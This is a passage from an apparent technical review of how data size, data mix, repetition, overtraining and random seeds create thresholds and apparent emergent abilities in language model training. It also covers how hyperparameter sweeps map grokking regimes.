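By contrast, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that wider models needed less data to learn addition with remainders. A model with a width of 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training sums, while one with a width of 32 needed 4,000. The widths in between followed the same trend. They trained 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size.

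Their explanation extends earlier work by Varma and colleagues, in which memorizing the sums competes with learning the general rule for addition. Memorizing requires larger weights as the dataset grows, while the weights for the general rule stay the same. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors the general rule once the dataset is big enough. In this account, the critical data size is the point where the two solutions are equally efficient.

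Zhu and colleagues define the term differently, as they acknowledge. But the difference in definitions can't explain much of the conflict, because Huang and colleagues also located the critical size by looking at when test accuracy became high. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Addition has a short rule that gets every answer right, and sentiment doesn't, so a large model might gain less from a general solution to sentiment and fit the quirks of individual reviews instead. The sentiment experiments also used different regularization, with weights that started ten times too large and a weight decay 100 times weaker than in Zhu's own addition experiments.

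Both results could also be true. Huang and colleagues measured how many randomly labelled sums a model could memorize, and found that larger models could memorize more. A model with a width of 8 could not memorize 3,000 sums, and with some seeds it began to generalize instead, because it had no other way to lower its loss. A somewhat larger model can memorize everything and may never generalize, while a still larger one generalizes again. Test accuracy with a small dataset can therefore rise, fall and rise again as the model grows, a pattern called *double descent*. Someone who tested only the sizes where accuracy falls would conclude that larger models need more data.

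It is unclear whether the IMDB models were in the falling part. Zhu's group varied model size only on reviews, and Huang's group studied only arithmetic and memorization. Training the same range of model sizes on both tasks, with the same initialization and weight decay tuned separately for each size, would mostly settle the question. For now, there is no general rule for whether larger models need more or less data to generalize.

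### How the share of one source creates a threshold

Real training text contains many tasks, which compete for the model's capacity. When Huang and colleagues mixed addition with a task that could only be memorized, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until models were about 1,570 times as large as a model that learned addition when trained on it alone.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition in actual language models. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and used templates to turn these facts into sentences. They then mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. A model had to complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is"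 with exactly the right words.

With the share of biographies fixed, small models remembered almost none of them, but above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly to over 60 percent. A larger share lowered this threshold. With the size fixed at 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero as the share of biographies rose from 10 to 25 percent, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30 percent and about 80 percent at a share of 40 percent.

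The thresholds also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring didn't create them. With biographies making up 20 percent of the data, Gu and colleagues kept training the 70-million-parameter model for 512 billion tokens. Each biography had appeared about 3,000 times by then, and the model had still memorized almost none, so too little training doesn't explain the thresholds either.

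They also measured how long the 70-million-parameter model took to learn a fixed portion of the facts. At shares above 40 percent, halving the share doubled the training time, as expected if each fact had to appear a certain number of times. At smaller shares, the time grew much faster. A power law fitted to shares of 30 percent and above underestimated the time at 25 percent by a factor of more than 2.9. So a model trained below the threshold might eventually learn the facts, but only after an impractical amount of training.

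Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Earlier work estimated that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 75 million parameters can hold about 150 million bits. Total loss is lowest when each bit is used where it reduces the loss most. If every biography is equally common, a bit used on any of them reduces the loss by the same amount. A bit used on web text reduces the loss a lot at first, when it captures common patterns, and less later. The model therefore stores only web patterns until another bit used on them would reduce the loss no more than a bit used on biographies.

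Suppose that web loss falls as a power of the capacity M spent on it, C + A·M^(−α). The value of one more bit is then proportional to (1 − r) · M^(−α−1) for web text, where r is the share of biographies, and to r for biographies. Gu's group estimated α at 0.283. Suppose also that the biographies contain 50 million bits in total, and that at a share of 10 percent they become worth storing once web text has taken up 200 million bits. (Both figures are invented.) For the model with 150 million bits, this gives:

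| Share of biographies | Bits that web text takes first (millions) | Biography information stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0% |
| 14% | 149 | 3% |
| 17% | 124 | 52% |
| 20% | 106 | 87% |
| 22% | 97 | 100% |

The model has three times the capacity needed to store the biographies, but it stores none of them when they make up 10 percent of the training data. When they make up 20 percent, it stores 87 percent of them. The increase is steep but continuous, so it is a threshold rather than a jump as this report uses those terms. Gu and colleagues call it a phase transition.

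The same reasoning gives a prediction for individual facts. A fact is worth storing only if it appears more often than a threshold frequency, which falls as the model grows:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu's group divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different rates, and looked for the rate at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 percent. The measured exponent was 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 predicted by an argument that considers only the model's capacity. With the measured exponent, doubling the size of a model lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times as rare, compared with about 2.4 times for the predicted one.

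The evidence from commercial-scale models is weaker. Gu's group tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions about Wikipedia topics, using monthly page views as a proxy for how often each fact appears in training text. The popularity a fact needed for a model to learn it generally fell with model size, in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, but the slope differed between families.

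Removing some facts from the training data can raise the total number a model learns, as expected if the frequency of each fact is what matters. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had an accuracy near zero. When Gu's group kept a random 56 percent of the biographies and repeated them more often within the same kind of mixture, accuracy over the whole set rose to about 40 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy was again near zero. Another remedy is to keep all the facts and add them again in a compressed form, such as a line with only a name, a birth date and an occupation. For a set of real Wikipedia biographies, adding such lines, amounting to 30 percent of the original text, increased the number of facts learned twentyfold.

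Wikipedia probably has no single threshold, because its facts vary widely in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less apparent in such mixed sources. If so, a developer who raised Wikipedia's share of the training data would see smooth improvement, even if each fact had its own threshold.

### When more kinds of task change the algorithm

The variety of training data can also affect a model, separately from the amount. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where variety determines which of two algorithms the model uses.

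Their small transformers read a series of up to 16 examples, each a list of eight numbers x and a result y. A hidden list of eight weights w produced every result in the series, with some random noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The model had to predict each y from the examples before it. Each choice of w is one task. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks in advance, and each training series used one of them with new values of x and new noise. This let them change the number of tasks without changing the amount of data.

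The model can make predictions in two ways. It can memorize the training tasks and average those that fit the examples so far. No method does better on the training tasks. It can also use *ridge regression*, which estimates w from the examples alone, with a slight pull towards zero, and works for any task.

The two methods give different answers on a new task. Suppose there is one weight instead of eight, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The model sees four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 5. The memorizing method estimates w as 3, because 3 fits the examples far better than 1. Ridge regression estimates w as 20/(4 + 0.25), or about 4.7.

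With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' predictions closely matched the memorizing method. They moved towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. This crossover was smooth at a fixed amount of training. To see whether it sharpened with more series per task, Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the batch size. More training data made the models more like the memorizing method below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. The models above the threshold moved towards ridge regression even though they had seen only a finite set of tasks and could have lowered their training loss by memorizing it. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold.

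This is better evidence for a phase transition than most papers offer. The order parameter is the distance between the model's predictions and those of a known algorithm, so it doesn't depend on a chosen cutoff score, and models below and above the threshold diverge as the data grow. However, the largest batches were only four times the size of the smallest. Raventós's group also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But a finite run cannot rule out that the models above the threshold would start memorizing much later.

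The threshold depends on the model and the training settings. More layers or greater width raised it in the smaller transformer, but greater width made no difference in the larger one. Stronger weight decay lowered it, although the models' predictions got worse. So here a model with more capacity to memorize can need more varied data before it generalizes, as happened on IMDB but not on addition.

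Below the threshold, training on more unique examples of the same tasks made the models worse at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues ask what would count as a task in ordinary text. That question is still open, so nobody can yet say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

### How many passes over the same text help

Developers who run short of new text can train on the old text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues provided the first widely tested rule for how much this helps. They trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

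They extended the Chinchilla law by replacing the token budget with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. For 10 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (billions) |
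|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 16 | 160 | 105 |
| 64 | 640 | 158 |

No number of passes can be worth more than 160 billion fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that repetition gives meaningful gains up to about 16 passes. That number is a convenient marker for a gradual crossover, since under the formula the 15th, 16th and 17th passes are worth about 41, 38 and 36 percent as much as fresh text.

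The formula's one clear flaw is that D′ never falls, even though a model that repeats its data too often overfits and its loss on new text goes up. Muennighoff's group saw this, for example at 44 passes, but didn't try to model it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, asked how low the loss can go with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With the usual settings, increasing either the number of passes over the data or the size of the model eventually raised the loss. A 300-million-parameter model did best at 8 passes and got worse with more. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even with the number of passes and learning rate tuned for each.

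Tuning the weight decay as well made the second turning point disappear. The best values were between 0.8 and 3.2, up to about 30 times the customary 0.1. With these settings, the best number of passes doubled at every model size from 300 million parameters up, and larger models were always better. The loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

Larger models did worse on a fixed dataset with a single weight decay, but better with tuned weight decay. This complicates the work on critical data size, because Zhu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 for every model on IMDB. Their larger models may have needed stronger weight decay rather than more reviews.

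Kim and colleagues got further gains from *ensembles*, groups of models trained separately whose outputs are averaged. Three 300-million-parameter models together had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best ensemble, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that this factor would reach 5.17 if the number and size of the models were unlimited.

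They had kept the batch size fixed, but Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batch size matters too. Min trained models of three sizes on 1 billion unique tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences worked best, whereas public models of similar size have used 512 to 2,048. For the largest model, the smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Min improved the results further by cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, using the same weights to read tokens in and predict them, and applying weight decay to those weights.

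| Model | Best number of passes, batch of 512 | Best number, tuned batch | Best number, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million parameters | 40 | 112 | 240 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The likely reason is that small batches make each update noisier, which hinders memorization. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower loss on its training text with a batch of 512 than with a batch of 64, but a higher loss on new text. With a batch of 16, the training loss was lower still and the loss on new text was worse again, so noise can't be the full explanation. Near the best batch size, weight decay mattered much less, and 0.3 was the best value from the first pass to the last.

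These numbers are consistent with the finding that repeated text loses its value quickly, because a 200th pass can still help, but only very little. Min looked for the point where repetition stops helping at all, not for how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one, which was the question Muennighoff's group studied. Training for that many passes can also be impractical, because small batches mean more steps, which must run one after another. In an extrapolation that Min calls illustrative, a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would do best with about 214 passes and would take over 22 years to train.

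The experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens, and use only one model design. Still, the point where repetition starts to hurt moved by a factor of four to six although the data stayed the same, so it depends on the training method as much as on the text.

### When long pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Even with plenty of fresh text, longer pretraining may not produce a better model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The pretrained model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion scored up to 3 percent lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge.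 It was about as good as the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this decline *catastrophic overtraining*.

These checkpoints came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in token count. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second experiment that avoided it. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights, or fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics and code, and measured the loss on ordinary web text. For a given amount of noise or a given fine-tuning learning rate, the damage always grew with the length of pretraining. At first the model improved faster than the damage grew, so the final loss fell. With strong enough noise or a high enough fine-tuning learning rate, the damage later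 grew faster than the model improved, and the final loss rose.

They proved a version of this for a simple network that multiplies two d × d matrices and learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of variance γ² hits every weight, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 then makes the noisy network worse by at least 0.06, because the noise that comes with the feature outweighs its benefit. Only features stronger than 0.5 can help. More noise raises this threshold and makes the turning point come earlier.

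The turning point therefore depends on how much the developer changes the model after pretraining, not only on the pretrained model. A lower fine-tuning learning rate can delay or remove it, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for the new task, some but not all combinations still got worse with longer pretraining.

They found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B began to decline after 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at about 17 trillion tokens. For comparison, Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion.

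Later work attributes catastrophic overtraining more to the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured the *sharpness* of checkpoints from five language models by adding random noise to their weights and recording how much their predictions changed. Sharpness rose when the pretraining learning rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning changed internal representations by about the same amount at every checkpoint until the learning rate began to fall, and then by much more. Because developers choose when to lower the learning rate, the timing is good evidence that the decay causes the larger changes.

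That could account for much of the decline in OLMo-1B. It doesn't fully explain the small models, which all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with longer training. But a longer run with the same schedule shape also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of longer training from that of low learning rates.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests ways to limit the increase in loss that fine-tuning causes. It describes this increase as the product of the sharpness in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights and the square of the distance they move. At 192 billion tokens, models pretrained with a higher peak learning rate were less sharp in that direction and had a lower loss after fine-tuning. An optimizer designed to avoid sharp solutions had the same effect.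 Both results suggest that a developer can postpone overtraining by changing the pretraining settings, without reducing the amount of training text.

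## Why runs that differ only in random seed disagree

Many of the thresholds found so far are based on one or a few runs per setting. The seed hardly affects the average loss. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.008 nats. It was 0.0076 when they varied only the initial weights and 0.0072 when they varied only the data order, so either source of randomness alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

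Individual predictions vary far more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each size of the PolyPythia models. The seeds grew more alike up to about step 256, while they learned word frequencies, and then sharply less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly drew together again, but the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so two models can both get closer to real text while getting further from each other. Seeds disagreed most about rare words and about content words such as nouns. (The learning rate was warming up during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.)

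The same models also disagree about answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The statistic settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a value of 0.5 means that two seeds pick the same answer about 62 percent of the time, even when their overall scores are nearly equal.

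Larger models can also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

### How a gradual rise can look like a jump

Suppose that a model either learns an ability or doesn't, and that the probability of learning it is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing sizes. Nothing abrupt happens to this probability. A developer trains one model at each size and plots the results:

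| What the four runs show, from smallest to largest | Probability |
|---|---|
| One failure, then three successes | 15% |
| Two failures, then two successes | 23% |
| Three failures, then one success | 15% |
| A success at one size and a failure at a larger one | 39% |
| Four successes or four failures | 8% |

The probability of two failures followed by two successes, for example, is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.23. The first three rows each show a single jump from failure to success, and together they make up 54 percent of cases. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure and each find a sharp threshold, but at different sizes. In the 39 percent of cases with a reversal, a developer might be tempted to blame a bad run and train that model again.

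Training three models at each size and reporting the median makes the illusion stronger. The median is a success whenever at least two of the three runs succeed, so the probabilities of success at the four sizes become 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90. A single clean jump then appears 70 percent of the time. The average over many runs would show the steady rise.

### Hundreds of seeds on addition and counting

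Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for this effect with enough runs to detect it. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. They also trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per size.

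At many model sizes, the results were bimodal. As the addition models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at one size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy also rose more gradually, apart from one step discussed below. Accuracy plotted against size for a single seed number could show either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights at each size, so such a series is a set of independent draws, like the one in the example.

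Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, as in the dispute over metrics. To check, Zhao and colleagues averaged the highest token loss in each answer over the test. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and it is sensitive to a single poorly predicted token that makes an answer wrong. The addition results still formed two clusters by this measure.

The clusters appeared abruptly. Below a certain size, every run failed. Successful addition runs appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and they were already well separated from the failures. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. It is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, so someone with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high. Overestimating the threshold is the dangerous error in a safety test, since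 a small model may have failed because of its random seed.

It is uncertain how abrupt the onset is, because only whole layers can be added and going from one head to two doubles the width. Even 200 seeds would often produce no successes if the success rate were below about 1 percent.

Luck can also hide the benefit of a larger model. On a counting task, making the models wider at a fixed depth first lowered their average accuracy and then raised it. The initial drop occurred only because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the average among successful runs rose throughout. A graph of the overall average would have suggested that larger models were worse at counting.

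### The same pattern in language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training all the parameters on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated this with 80 reinitializations for each mix.

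With 5 percent multiple-choice data, most runs scored close to zero on the MMLU test. With 10 percent, one cluster of runs scored near zero and another 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that score with only 10 percent multiple-choice data.

Guessing gives 25 percent on this test, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give valid answers. The gap between the clusters therefore mostly reflects whether the model had relearned the answer format, and only partly how much knowledge it had recovered.

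The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. For runs with 10 percent multiple-choice data, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution, and got p < 0.001. The loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the same kind of runs. Ordinary variation in training would not obviously split only the MMLU loss into two clusters.

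All 80 runs continued training from the same inherited lower layers, so the experiment measures how reliably a damaged model recovers a skill, not how often a model trained from scratch would acquire it.

A third experiment did start from scratch, on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main auxiliary verb. Only the second rule is correct for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With six layers, most of the 80 seeds produced models that learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent on such sentences, while some produced models that learned the wrong one and scored zero. With three layers, the scores formed a single cluster around 70 percent, apparently because the models were too small to apply either rule consistently.

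Here the average also jumped, from near zero to about 80 percent, when a tenth of the accompanying sentences had the structure that favours the correct rule. The success rate must have changed steeply, at least at the spacing tested, so a gradual change in each run's chance of success doesn't account for every sudden rise. A first-order phase transition would also give bimodal results. Ruling one out would take a finite-size test, which checks whether the range of conditions with mixed outcomes narrows as the models grow.

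### When each run learns

A run that fails a task at the end of training might have succeeded with more text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines when each run learns each task, using the fifty PolyPythia runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Each task is a single prompt. One prompt gives a sequence of numbers, then repeats it without the last number, which the model must supply. The paper counts an ability as having emerged if the correct token is the model's most likely next token.

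They used binary search to find the point of emergence. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, then looked earlier if the model got the answer right and later if it didn't, halving the range each time. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model never loses an answer it has learned, which they report was true for their tasks.

At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to repeat the sequence, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned at widely different times. If each run learns suddenly but at a different time, the average over runs still rises gradually.

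In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule didn't cause the jump. But for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens) apart, and a steady climb within that gap would look the same.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed inside the models:

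1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that got it right and recorded where each attention head looked.
2. They ran it through the checkpoint before that, but forced one head to use the later attention pattern.
3. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct token.
4. They forced the patterns of several of these heads at once.

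The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the missing performance. In the repetition task, one head had learned to look at the previous token and another at the token to copy, as in an induction circuit. The rest of the earlier model could evidently use the right attention patterns before the model could produce them. This is much stronger evidence than two curves rising together, though choosing the heads and measuring the recovery on the same prompt probably exaggerates the recovery.

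A single prompt is also a narrow definition of an ability. Emergence times differed between prompts for the same task, so a run can learn one instance of a task well before another. In a follow-up with several versions of the copying task, only seven of the ten largest models solved every version. The versions partly share a mechanism: on average, the sets of 16 important attention heads for two versions overlapped by 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen sets.

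Baherwani and colleagues studied why the random seed matters so much, using an artificial task in which each output bit depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding two of the right ones doesn't improve a model's predictions, so the loss stays flat until the attention heads find all three. Models trained with different seeds learned the patterns in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits, the flat stretches disappeared and the models learned almost at once. More heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately, and that might be part of why larger models learn earlier.

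### Forecasting an individual run

If a mechanism forms in stages, an early stage might give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims to predict when a particular run will learn induction by watching for the previous-token head that induction depends on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on a synthetic language with identical settings but different seeds. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attention to the previous token reached 0.10. Induction counted as learned when repetition made text at least 2 nats easier to predict on two consecutive tests.

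The runs set off the alarm in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before a run learned induction, about 15 percent of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

Howe then *pre-registered* further tests by publishing the rule and the criteria for success before training the new models. The rule was that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It held for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data, and for nine of ten runs on a new language.

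Howe also tried to break the rule and found two ways to do it. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between alarm and induction, so the rule could no longer predict induction a fixed number of steps after the alarm. And in a language where looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Howe fixed the first problem by predicting that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and the second by also requiring an early improvement in copying. The new timing rule was right for all five runs at another learning rate.

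But the repaired rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts a 1,375-step range, from step 6,105 to step 7,480. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in all 30 of the original runs, so someone who knew only the settings could have predicted a range only slightly wider. The rule is more useful at new settings, where no earlier runs show the usual timing. The rule's five successes out of five are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent.

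More importantly, all 30 runs learned induction. The other runs, which didn't learn it, had only one layer or no repetition in their data, so they couldn't have. Howe's experiments therefore forecast when a run will succeed, but not whether it will, which is what differs between runs with identical settings in the bimodal results. Van der Wal and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tried to predict the final performance of the PolyPythia runs from statistics of the weights. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable answer.

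Howe lists most of the other limits: the study covers one ability, small models and synthetic languages, and researchers already knew about the precursor. Most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor. The study also has a single author, who kept the pre-registrations in a personal repository instead of filing them with a third party. In public checkpoints from three model families, the previous-token head formed before induction, but those checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts for individual seeds.

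### How many seeds are enough

If a fraction p of runs succeed, the success rate measured from n seeds has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and 100 seeds, this is 0.05, and a 95 percent interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about 400 seeds. Smaller samples can still answer some questions:

| Seeds | 95% interval when about half succeed | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed | Chance of seeing both outcomes if the true rate is 20% |
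|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–91% (one success) | 37% | 48% |
| 10 | 19–81% | 74% | 89% |
| 30 | 31–69% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 97% | Over 99% |

(The third column uses a one-sided 95 percent bound.)

Three seeds are too few to estimate the success rate with any precision, but one clear success and one clear failure at the same settings are enough to show that the settings don't determine the outcome. Ten seeds at each size can distinguish rates that are far apart. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large as two successes out of ten at one size and eight out of ten at another would occur about 2 percent of the time. Distinguishing 40 percent from 60 percent, the middle step in the example, takes roughly 95 seeds at each size.

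For a continuous score, the number of seeds depends on the spread between runs, σ, and the difference to detect, Δ. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applied this calculation to reinforcement learning after pretraining and found that establishing a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per group, while a gain of 2 points takes about 100. Here σ is the spread between independent runs, not the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run.

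Loss varies so little between seeds that three runs can be enough to detect a small difference. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compared model designs with three seeds each. With so few seeds, a 95 percent interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, but a loss difference of 0.05 nats was still clear (p = 0.0004). Timing can be equally consistent. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained three seeds at each of six combinations of batch size and context length. Within each combination, induction heads formed at nearly the same time, consistent with the narrow range among Howe's runs.

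Few large-scale comparisons use even three seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. It used three seeds for most of its own comparisons, and in one set at 1.3 billion parameters, training diverged for one of the three. Samples this small can miss unusual runs. Two of the ten PolyPythia runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their loss and finished with low scores. A random choice of three of those ten seeds would have a 47 percent chance of including neither.

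## Using hyperparameter sweeps to map regimes

A hyperparameter sweep varies the settings, whereas rerunning with new seeds shows how much a result varies when the settings stay the same. With enough runs, the results of a sweep form a *phase diagram*, a map whose axes are control parameters and whose points are labelled with the regime found there. The phase diagram for water, for example, has temperature and pressure as its axes, and ice, liquid and vapour as its regions.

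To draw a phase diagram for a neural network, a researcher has to:

1. choose two settings as axes, such as learning rate and weight decay, and a grid of values to test;
2. train a model at each point of the grid and keep everything else the same;
3. label each run by a rule written down beforehand;
4. draw boundaries between neighbouring runs with different labels;
5. train again near the boundaries with new seeds, because luck is most likely to change the label there.

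The most detailed maps are of grokking, since the models involved are small enough to train thousands of times.

### Four regimes on one map

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, produced the map of regimes that later work builds on. Their simplest model learned to add two numbers from 0 to 9. One part, the embedding, gave each number a position on a line. The other, the decoder, computed the answer from the sum of two positions. Ignoring order, there are 55 possible pairs of numbers. The model trained on 45 of them, and the other ten tested whether it could generalize.

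They sorted the runs into four regimes:

- Comprehension: training and validation accuracy both pass 90 percent within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- Grokking: both pass 90 percent, but validation accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps later.
- Memorization: only training accuracy passes 90 percent.
- Confusion: neither does.

On maps of the decoder's learning rate against its weight decay, decoders with a high learning rate fell in the memorization regime when weight decay was low and in the confusion regime when it was high. Grokking formed a band between the comprehension and memorization regimes.

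The regime depends on how fast the embedding and the decoder learn relative to each other. If the embedding spaces the numbers evenly, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 give the same point, so a decoder that has learned one sum also gets the other right. If the decoder learns much faster than the embedding, it can memorize the training sums while the numbers are still out of order. Weight decay makes this memorization harder. The same four regimes appeared when the group trained a network on images of handwritten digits.

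The labels depend on details of the rule. With only ten validation sums, an accuracy above 90 percent means getting all ten right. A run that would have generalized at step 110,000, after training ended, counts as memorization. The 1,000-step gap also makes the comprehension label more likely at high learning rates. Suppose a run fits its training sums at step 500 and generalizes at step 1,200. If cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes both steps come ten times later, the gap grows from 700 steps to 7,000, and the label changes from comprehension to grokking even though the model learned in the same way.

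Later papers define grokking differently. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) requires 95 percent accuracy at the end of training, and validation accuracy below 50 percent when training accuracy reached 95 percent. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 90 percent accuracy on both the training and validation sets at the end, but does not require a delay between the two, so its grokking region includes what Liu's group would call comprehension. The size of the grokking region therefore can't be compared across these maps.

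### Comparing a boundary with theory

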